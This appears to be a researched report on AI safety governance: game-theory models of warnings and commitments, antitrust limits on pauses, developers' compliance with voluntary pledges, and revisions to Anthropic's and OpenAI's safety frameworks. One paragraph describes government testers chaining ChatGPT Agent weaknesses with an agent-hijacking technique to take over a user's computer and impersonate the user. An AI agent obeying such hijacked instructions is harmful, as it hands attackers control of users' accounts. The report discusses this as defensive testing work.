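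In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a hazard and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets defenders repair the weakness. It also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, because advanced projects turn up more hazards, and a rival may respond by making its next research investment sooner. An advanced laboratory has the most to lose from this, so it stays silent more often.

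In Ding's numerical example, among laboratories with evidence of danger, 18 per cent of the advanced ones publish it, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The rival speeds up after 61 per cent of the warnings. Warnings still lower the overall chance of an accident, but only by 0.024 percentage points. If a subsidy raises a laboratory's gain from publishing from 4 to 7, more laboratories publish, but the rival speeds up after every warning. Warnings then raise the chance of an accident by 0.077 percentage points.

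When Ding's original example includes a confidential channel to defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and accident risk falls by 0.159 points. That is more than six times the fall without the channel, even though a confidential report brings less protection than a public one. Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has estimated them for real companies. Ding also notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule.

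In Ding's model, if a laboratory's only reward for publishing a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always make accidents less likely, whatever numbers are used. This is because a laboratory would keep quiet if it expected its rival's reaction to do more harm than the repairs did good. The model includes no government, and the warnings work because somebody can repair the software. They would do little about a danger that can be removed only by withdrawing the AI system.

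### Promises with a penalty attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers that can choose whether to make a safety promise. Pairs of developers race for a prize of 10,000 over an average of 100 rounds. Each round, they divide a market benefit of 4 according to their speed. A safe developer pays 1 per round, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast. Han and colleagues vary the probability that an unsafe developer loses everything it has gained.

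At a probability of 0.6, by their formulas, each developer averages about 51 per round if both are safe and 31 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it gets 61 and the safe one gets 0.6. These payoffs rank in the same order as 3, 1, 5 and 0 in the two-developer game. The dilemma exists when the probability is between about 0.33 and 0.78. Below that range, both developers do better by being unsafe, and above it, safe development prevails unaided.

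Before racing, each developer may offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both offer. This gives five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe if the other commits too, otherwise unsafe; never punishes |
| AS-out | No | Always safe |
| AU-in | Yes | Always unsafe, so it breaks its promise |
| AU-out | No | Always unsafe, but honest about it |
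| PS | Yes | Like AS-in, but punishes a partner that breaks its promise |

Punishment slows the developer that broke its promise and, to some extent, the one that punishes it. In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to copy strategies that earn more. AU-out becomes the most common strategy when the risk is low, PS in the lower part of the dilemma range, and AS-out at higher risk. Commitments improve safety most clearly where punishing slows the punisher a lot. Developers that break their commitments can survive there, but unsafe development is still less common than when developers can punish but not commit. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

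PS succeeds because it punishes cheats and does not stay safe alone. The clause letting OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to a rival resembles the second feature, but it does not punish cheats.

Han and colleagues' result supports voluntary promises only if somebody can penalize developers who break them. They suggest public reputation and legal contracts could do this, but contracts rely on courts, so the state would still have a role even without an AI regulator. Their measure of what is best for everyone counts only the developers' payoffs. In the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's gains but harms nobody outside the race, so the model can't show that unsafe development is good for the public when the risk is low.

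People who play a similar game respond strongly to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices immediately brought faster progress and more money, but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference.

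In a later analysis of decisions by 338 participants, a rival's unsafe choice in one round nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next, at least in the main statistical models. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those in front. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and the players were not running companies. If developers react the same way, one company's broken promise could lead others to break theirs.

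### Could developers coordinate without a state?

In principle, developers could do the monitoring and impose the penalties themselves. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But in July, employees of several leading companies had signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort.

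American antitrust law is an obstacle to a firm agreement between AI labs to pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output. Even if the court considers the reasons, safety may not be an adequate defence. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

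Felstead applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model, and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself, greater if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, and greatest if they sign a formal agreement with each other. The features that would make companies keep to a pause, such as a duty to notify, verification and consequences for cheating, are also evidence of an unlawful agreement. The legally safest pause is therefore the one that changes a rival's incentives least.

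On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object only to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own. Even a weak case can deter cooperation, because a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and the possibility of triple damages.

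Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the companies didn't need to wait for one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse, though they proposed a structure for safety talks.

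Some lawyers think the companies already have room to cooperate. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer some protection for joint safety work. But sharing test methods or incident reports is easier to defend than agreeing to stop selling something, and the two-developer game is about that kind of agreement.

Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A waiver would be a smaller step that lets developers make their own agreement but gives no agency the power to stop a model. Developers would still have to detect and punish cheating themselves, and the agreement wouldn't bind a company that refused to join.

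## Have developers kept the safety promises they made to governments?

Developers have mostly kept their promises to publish documents and join forums. There is much less evidence that they have kept more demanding promises, such as protecting their models from theft, testing for every serious risk and telling governments what they find. Their record on these may be somewhat better than it appears, since few people can see confidential briefings.

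### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight safety commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses) and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy). They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on major new models, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

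The remaining promise, on sharing information, was looser. In the White House's September 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on subjects that included dangerous capabilities. The only firm duty was to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards. Companies would also engage with governments "as appropriate". All eight commitments applied only to models more powerful than the company's best existing model, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues.

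The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to include thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the most demanding clause, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company couldn't keep risks below those thresholds. The UK government put that clause near the top of its announcement.

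The Seoul signatories also agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, again "as appropriate". Neither set of commitments required a company to tell a government that a particular model had crossed a threshold.

Neither set included a penalty for breaking a promise. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, observed from the Paris summit that companies could withdraw at any time with few immediate repercussions. As an example, he cited a promise Google made to the public rather than to a government. After staff protests in 2018, the company said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped that promise in early 2025. Wildeford also saw some indirect pressure on companies to keep their promises, because backsliding can provoke public anger and new laws, and courts deciding whether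 a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. A promise that most of an industry keeps can therefore become a legal standard, and a careless company can be sued for not meeting it.

### How the White House promises fared

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. A company got a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the passage described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

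The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group scored higher because the promises fitted its business better. They doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence.

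Companies scored highest on their commitment to label AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92 per cent. Half of them made no such models and got most of their points automatically, but the other half still averaged 84 per cent. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The average is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 23 per cent in its results, and the whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets zero in the lower figure and full marks in the higher one. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders for finding flaws, averaging 34 per cent, with eight scoring zero.

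Individual indicators differed even more than whole commitments.

| What the company had to show | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum for sharing information on AI safety | 16 |
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| It publishes safety evaluations | 5 |
| It shares non-public information with a government | 2 |
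| It red-teams for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with a government. Both had signed agreements giving a US agency access to their models for testing. All sixteen companies belonged to a consortium run by the same agency, but the researchers found no evidence that members used it to tell the government anything that wasn't already public. Meta said it had fulfilled the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave Meta credit for reporting to the public but not for reporting to a government.

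A score of zero on an indicator means that the researchers found too little public evidence that the company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish such evidence, so a company could have briefed officials every week and still scored zero for sharing information with government. Companies also have good reasons not to describe in detail how they guard their model weights.

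One check on this problem is to ask the companies, as Melissa Heikkilä did for *MIT Technology Review* in July 2024. Six of the first seven signatories replied. She found progress on red-teaming and labelling but less on information sharing, and Wang and colleagues write that their results largely agree with hers. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although the companies' short replies were still their own accounts of what they had done.

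The 53 per cent average is also a poor guide to frontier developers, because it includes companies that build few models of their own and had little reason to write about guarding model weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, then had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They averaged 74 per cent. Even that figure doesn't measure how much the promises changed what companies did, because a company gets the same point for something it would have done anyway.

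### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or it hasn't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when they signed. Wildeford lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 among those that released theirs around the time of the Paris summit. METR (2025) lists twelve companies with frameworks, and the other four, Naver, Cohere, Magic and Nvidia, had published theirs by March. So any of the twelve that missed the February deadline was at most a few weeks late.

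Ten of those twelve companies were among the original sixteen signatories, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of who has published, also covers the other eight of the twenty eventual signatories. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had produced nothing. IBM had summarized its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR still counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, so no other company had published one in nine months.

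By June 2026, more than two years after promising in Seoul to publish a safety framework, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not done so. Mistral may have written one that the public can't read, because it has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies give a framework to the EU's AI Office.

The record looks better if we count the documents than if we judge their contents. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, reported nine days after the deadline that most of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept the Seoul promise. It named Mistral, which had not published a framework, but also Meta and xAI, which had.

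*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable, although the standard is severe for a young industry, as the graders acknowledge.

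Companies received some of their lowest marks for defining how much risk they would tolerate, a central part of the Seoul promise. None scored as much as 25 per cent. Many frameworks relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has broken its promise.

### A scorecard from 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They measured each company against a fixed standard rather than against its rivals, and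 decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The Institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Seoul framework | Commitment to notify a government | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Reports that the law requires | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published | No written requirement | C |
| Google DeepMind | Published | "Aims to" share information on unmitigated risks | C |
| Meta | Published | Summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" | D+ |
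| Z.ai | Signed but not published | Chinese legal duty to report unlawful content | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Chinese legal duty to report unlawful content | D− |
| xAI | Published | None found | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Chinese legal duty to report unlawful content | F |
| Mistral | Signed but not published | None found | F |

The third column is more useful here than the grades. OpenAI's entry is its own survey answer and excludes legally required reports. None of the nine developers had unconditionally promised to tell a government about a dangerous model.

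Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so, but did not say which members or what they had shared.

The overall grades don't measure whether companies kept their promises, because they also reflect test scores, military contracts and lobbying. The indicators include whether a company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The Institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Still, the experts had evidence on many of the practices that Wang and colleagues had examined eighteen months earlier, and they gave no company better than a C+.

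### Testing by agreement

Developers have a better record of letting governments test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, does this testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute does it in Britain. Neither body's agreements with developers are based on a law that requires testing.

The British arrangement started slowly. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, eight companies agreed to give deeper access to future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a *Politico* report from the following April that three of four major developers had not yet provided the promised access.

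Access has since become routine for some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. After a change of president, the new administration renegotiated the agreements but kept them in place. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

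OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a July 2025 test in which CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The weaknesses at first seemed useless to an attacker, but CAISI's team combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, in which an attacker tricks the agent into following the wrong instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

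The British institute worked with OpenAI from May 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse. Its staff could study unreleased versions of the safeguards and switch some off to test the others. They submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforces its rules and how it trains its filters. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that the testing led to concrete security improvements at both companies.

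These accounts come from the companies and agencies involved, which had an interest in describing a success. Nobody has published a list of the 40 evaluations, so outsiders can't work out what share of new models the government saw or how often developers ignored what it told them. OpenAI's answers to a Future of Life Institute survey show other limits. External testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company. Outside testers also need OpenAI's approval to publish their findings before release, and some government findings never become public.

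Even so, this is evidence against the broadest version of the cheap-talk argument. CAISI could not order OpenAI to change ChatGPT Agent, but its warning led to a repair within a day. The repair also served OpenAI's commercial interests, because the flaw let strangers impersonate users, and the company got expert help in finding it. Testing agreements leave the release decision with the developer, so their record is weak evidence of what a developer would do if testers found a danger that it could remove only by withdrawing the model.

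### Do developers keep the cheap promises and break the costly ones?

If nobody enforces a promise, a developer should be more likely to keep it when doing so takes little money or effort. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), which models responsible-AI promises as signals, predicts partial compliance when outsiders have only weak rights to audit a company, and Wang and colleagues found partial compliance. At first sight, the White House scores fit this pattern well, with full marks for joining a forum and low marks for securing model weights.

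But outsiders can usually check the easy promises more readily than the hard ones. Wang and colleagues would have found the same pattern if every company had kept all its promises but said nothing about its security. A fairer test would compare promises that outsiders can check equally well but that differ in how hard they are to keep.

All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations. The Foundation Model Transparency Index pointed out that publishing capabilities helps to sell the product. Similarly, ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories published a framework, but none of the frameworks scored even 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would accept. Writing a framework takes some staff time, whereas a precise limit could one day force the company to hold back a product.

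The most demanding promise was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company couldn't contain. The Seoul text makes no exception based on what rivals do. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

The burden of keeping a promise doesn't fully explain whether companies kept it. Six Seoul signatories never published any framework, though publishing one was the easiest part of that promise. Half the White House signatories got no credit for rewarding people who report flaws, though a large company can easily afford such rewards. Anthropic's go up to $35,000. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, perhaps because the promise was too vague to show what would count. Nobody has measured the burden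 of keeping each promise, so any ranking of them rests on judgement. The data only modestly support the prediction.

Outsiders can't tell whether developers keep their promises to inform governments. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done to meet it. For danger notifications, this report could be very short. If it listed the dates on which a developer contacted an agency and the names of the models concerned, outsiders could check the promise without reading the warnings.

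## How have developers changed their own danger thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened important parts of their safety frameworks, and they made several of these changes when a model was close to the relevant threshold. They have also added reporting and oversight, and between September and November 2026 each announced that it had reached one of its most serious thresholds. This history supports the premise that developers can move their thresholds, but it gives less support to the suspicion that they do so to avoid ever crossing one.

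### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the central promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would have to pause until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 dealt mainly with the risk that people with modest resources might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, intending to fill them in as models improved.

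The promise always had an exception for what other developers did, and that exception widened. In 2023, Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. By version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. To do so, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

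Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a changelog covering every revision since the first. Version 2.0, from October 2024, added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It also demoted the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help to a "checkpoint", which triggered more testing instead of stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards.

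Some of the loosening in version 2.0 followed Anthropic's own lapses. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and had not designed the tests in one area to leave the required sixfold margin for further scaling. The lapses were small and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but in both cases it changed the rule to fit its practice, lengthening the testing interval to six months and dropping the fixed margin.

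The spring 2025 revisions came much closer to a live decision. On 31 March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had developed models at the current one. It put ASL-3 into effect that May, so the old rule would have required ASL-4 tests by about then. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved up a level. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately well-resourced states.

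On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which sets out which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing its model weights. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking its safeguards than through theft by an employee. This may well be right, but the reasoning given in the changelog doesn't depend on any discovery made that spring, and the change made the standard easier to meet in the month when Anthropic first had to meet it.

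### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole document with version 3.0. In a post explaining the decision, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds had largely achieved what it had originally hoped for within the company and among its rivals. The policy had pushed its staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

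Anthropic also hoped the thresholds would work as warnings. When a model reached a serious one, the company would apply safeguards and use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act as well. The company reported that this mostly hadn't happened, for two reasons that match the two faults in danger notifications.

One problem was that Anthropic couldn't say clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but it admitted that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by anyone else.

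Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly. Policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic thought that discussion of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". This is unusually direct evidence for the cheap-talk argument, since it comes from a company that had planned to send the warnings. But the company was also explaining why it should be released from a promise, which is a reason to treat its account with some care.

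Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the top step of its five-step security scale as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

These difficulties led Anthropic to make a collective-action argument that a careful developer pausing alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its own ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concluded that a company should promise only what it will do whatever its rivals do, and recommend the rest to the whole industry. The weakness is that every developer can reason this way, and none will pause if they all do.

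The policy now has one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two differ most clearly on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect a model with this capability at roughly the fourth level of RAND's scale. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. In March 2025, its comparable threshold, which covered help to state weapons programmes, required more than ASL-3.

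Version 3.0 also went further than any earlier exception based on rivals' behavior. Version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer behaved recklessly. Version 3.0 released Anthropic from the higher requirements whether or not another developer had behaved recklessly.

### What Anthropic still promises

No law requires Anthropic to have this policy in its present form, and the board can amend it, so its promises bind the company only as long as it chooses to keep them. Many are firmly worded, though. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. It will let staff report breaches anonymously and never use a non-disparagement clause to stop them from raising safety concerns. It must publish every change to the policy by the day it takes effect. The closest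 thing left to its old promise to notify the government is a commitment to draw up recommendations for detecting and responding to the most likely threats, and share them with policymakers, if a model crosses the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons.

An appendix on competitors, published with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), contains what remains of the promise to pause. It covers three situations. In the table, "highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

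| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Its rivals are careful | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it does |
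| A rival has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers the case that worries people most, in which Anthropic is level with its rivals and just one of them is careless. Anthropic could then go ahead, though it would have to explain itself in a Risk Report and might need the approval of its board and trust. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, and in April 2026 it added a sentence clarifying that it could.

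In terms of the two-developer game, Anthropic has promised to hold if its rival holds and made no promise if its rival releases. This strategy makes sense when both developers fear a shared disaster and each can see what the other is doing. But the appendix requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

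The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are weaker still. The company calls them public goals "against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments. It has nevertheless met some of them. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an automated system that could match the outside hackers Anthropic pays to find ways around its biological-weapons filters. According to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had met that goal by 6 October 2026.

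### The threshold for automated AI research

The threshold for AI research is the best test of the timing question, because Anthropic revised it repeatedly while its models were approaching it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force. It said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to describe the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. It was already publishing much of this voluntarily in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the rewrite spared it little immediate work.

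Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy used a new test of whether AI could compress two years of past progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic chose the overall rate, which is harder to double because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice as much progress. The company said on its website that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged in the changelog that this part involved "some substantive changes".

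In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic made the test more demanding again. Progress must now be twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. If that past rate was a ninefold improvement a year, doubling it means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement. The threshold would not be met if a chip shortage would have slowed progress to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools brought it back up to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it, but progress would be no faster than before.

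Anthropic argues that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate of progress gives no particular reason to expect an acceleration. This is a reasonable view of the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research without triggering it. The change also affects other parts of the policy, because the external review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and both promises to delay depend on a model being "highly capable". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate sections on this change and on the company's May change to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

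Four months after raising the threshold, Anthropic announced that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026) quotes a 10 November filing for the company's planned share sale, in which Anthropic bases this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the wording of version 3.4 covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it observes.

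Anthropic announced the crossing on the basis of a forecast, when it could have waited for a model that clearly qualified. This is evidence against the view that it rewrote the threshold to avoid crossing it. The announcement may have had less flattering motives, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose such things and may also gain from telling investors that its research is about to speed up. Anthropic had not changed the policy again by 2 December, three weeks after the filing, when the newest version it listed was still 3.4.

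### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, sorted models into four levels of risk, and the April 2025 version kept only the top two, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the new version, accepts that Low and Medium were arguably unnecessary, since every new model was at least Low and people agreed that Medium ones could be released, but it argues that the full scale had helped people compare models. According to the critique, Critical used to mean that OpenAI should stop training the model and ideally return to an earlier copy. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI can continue development at that level once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

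The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards, which in practice means lowering them, after a rival releases a model without protections. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed. It must also announce the adjustment, remain more protective than the rival, and avoid adding meaningfully to the overall risk.

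Two of these conditions become easier to meet as the rival behaves worse. If the rival has no safeguards, very modest ones count as "more protective". And once a dangerous system is freely available, a second one may add little risk, which makes the test of added harm easy to pass. The requirement to make a public announcement is more useful because it lets outsiders dispute the company's reasoning. OpenAI's clause is still narrower than Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI keeps its requirements unless a rival has released a system, which outsiders can observe. Anthropic has stopped promising the strictest safeguards and will delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are behind or are being careful.

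OpenAI introduced the clause, which loosened its rules, only about three months before it first treated a product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

### The missing rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, but the announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), contains neither the new text nor a date for it. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September under the existing framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, has sections on containing, testing and monitoring models and on disclosing incidents, but none on a new framework. No new version appears to have come out by then, so the definition of Critical has not changed.

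The delay is awkward because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, its staff had to decide on safeguards for a Critical model when they already had one. The company now requires its strictest security for work on Astra. It also requires monitoring whenever it trains models above a certain capability with tools, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the training being monitored. Here OpenAI tightened its practice before updating the text, the opposite of what one would expect from the cheap-talk argument.

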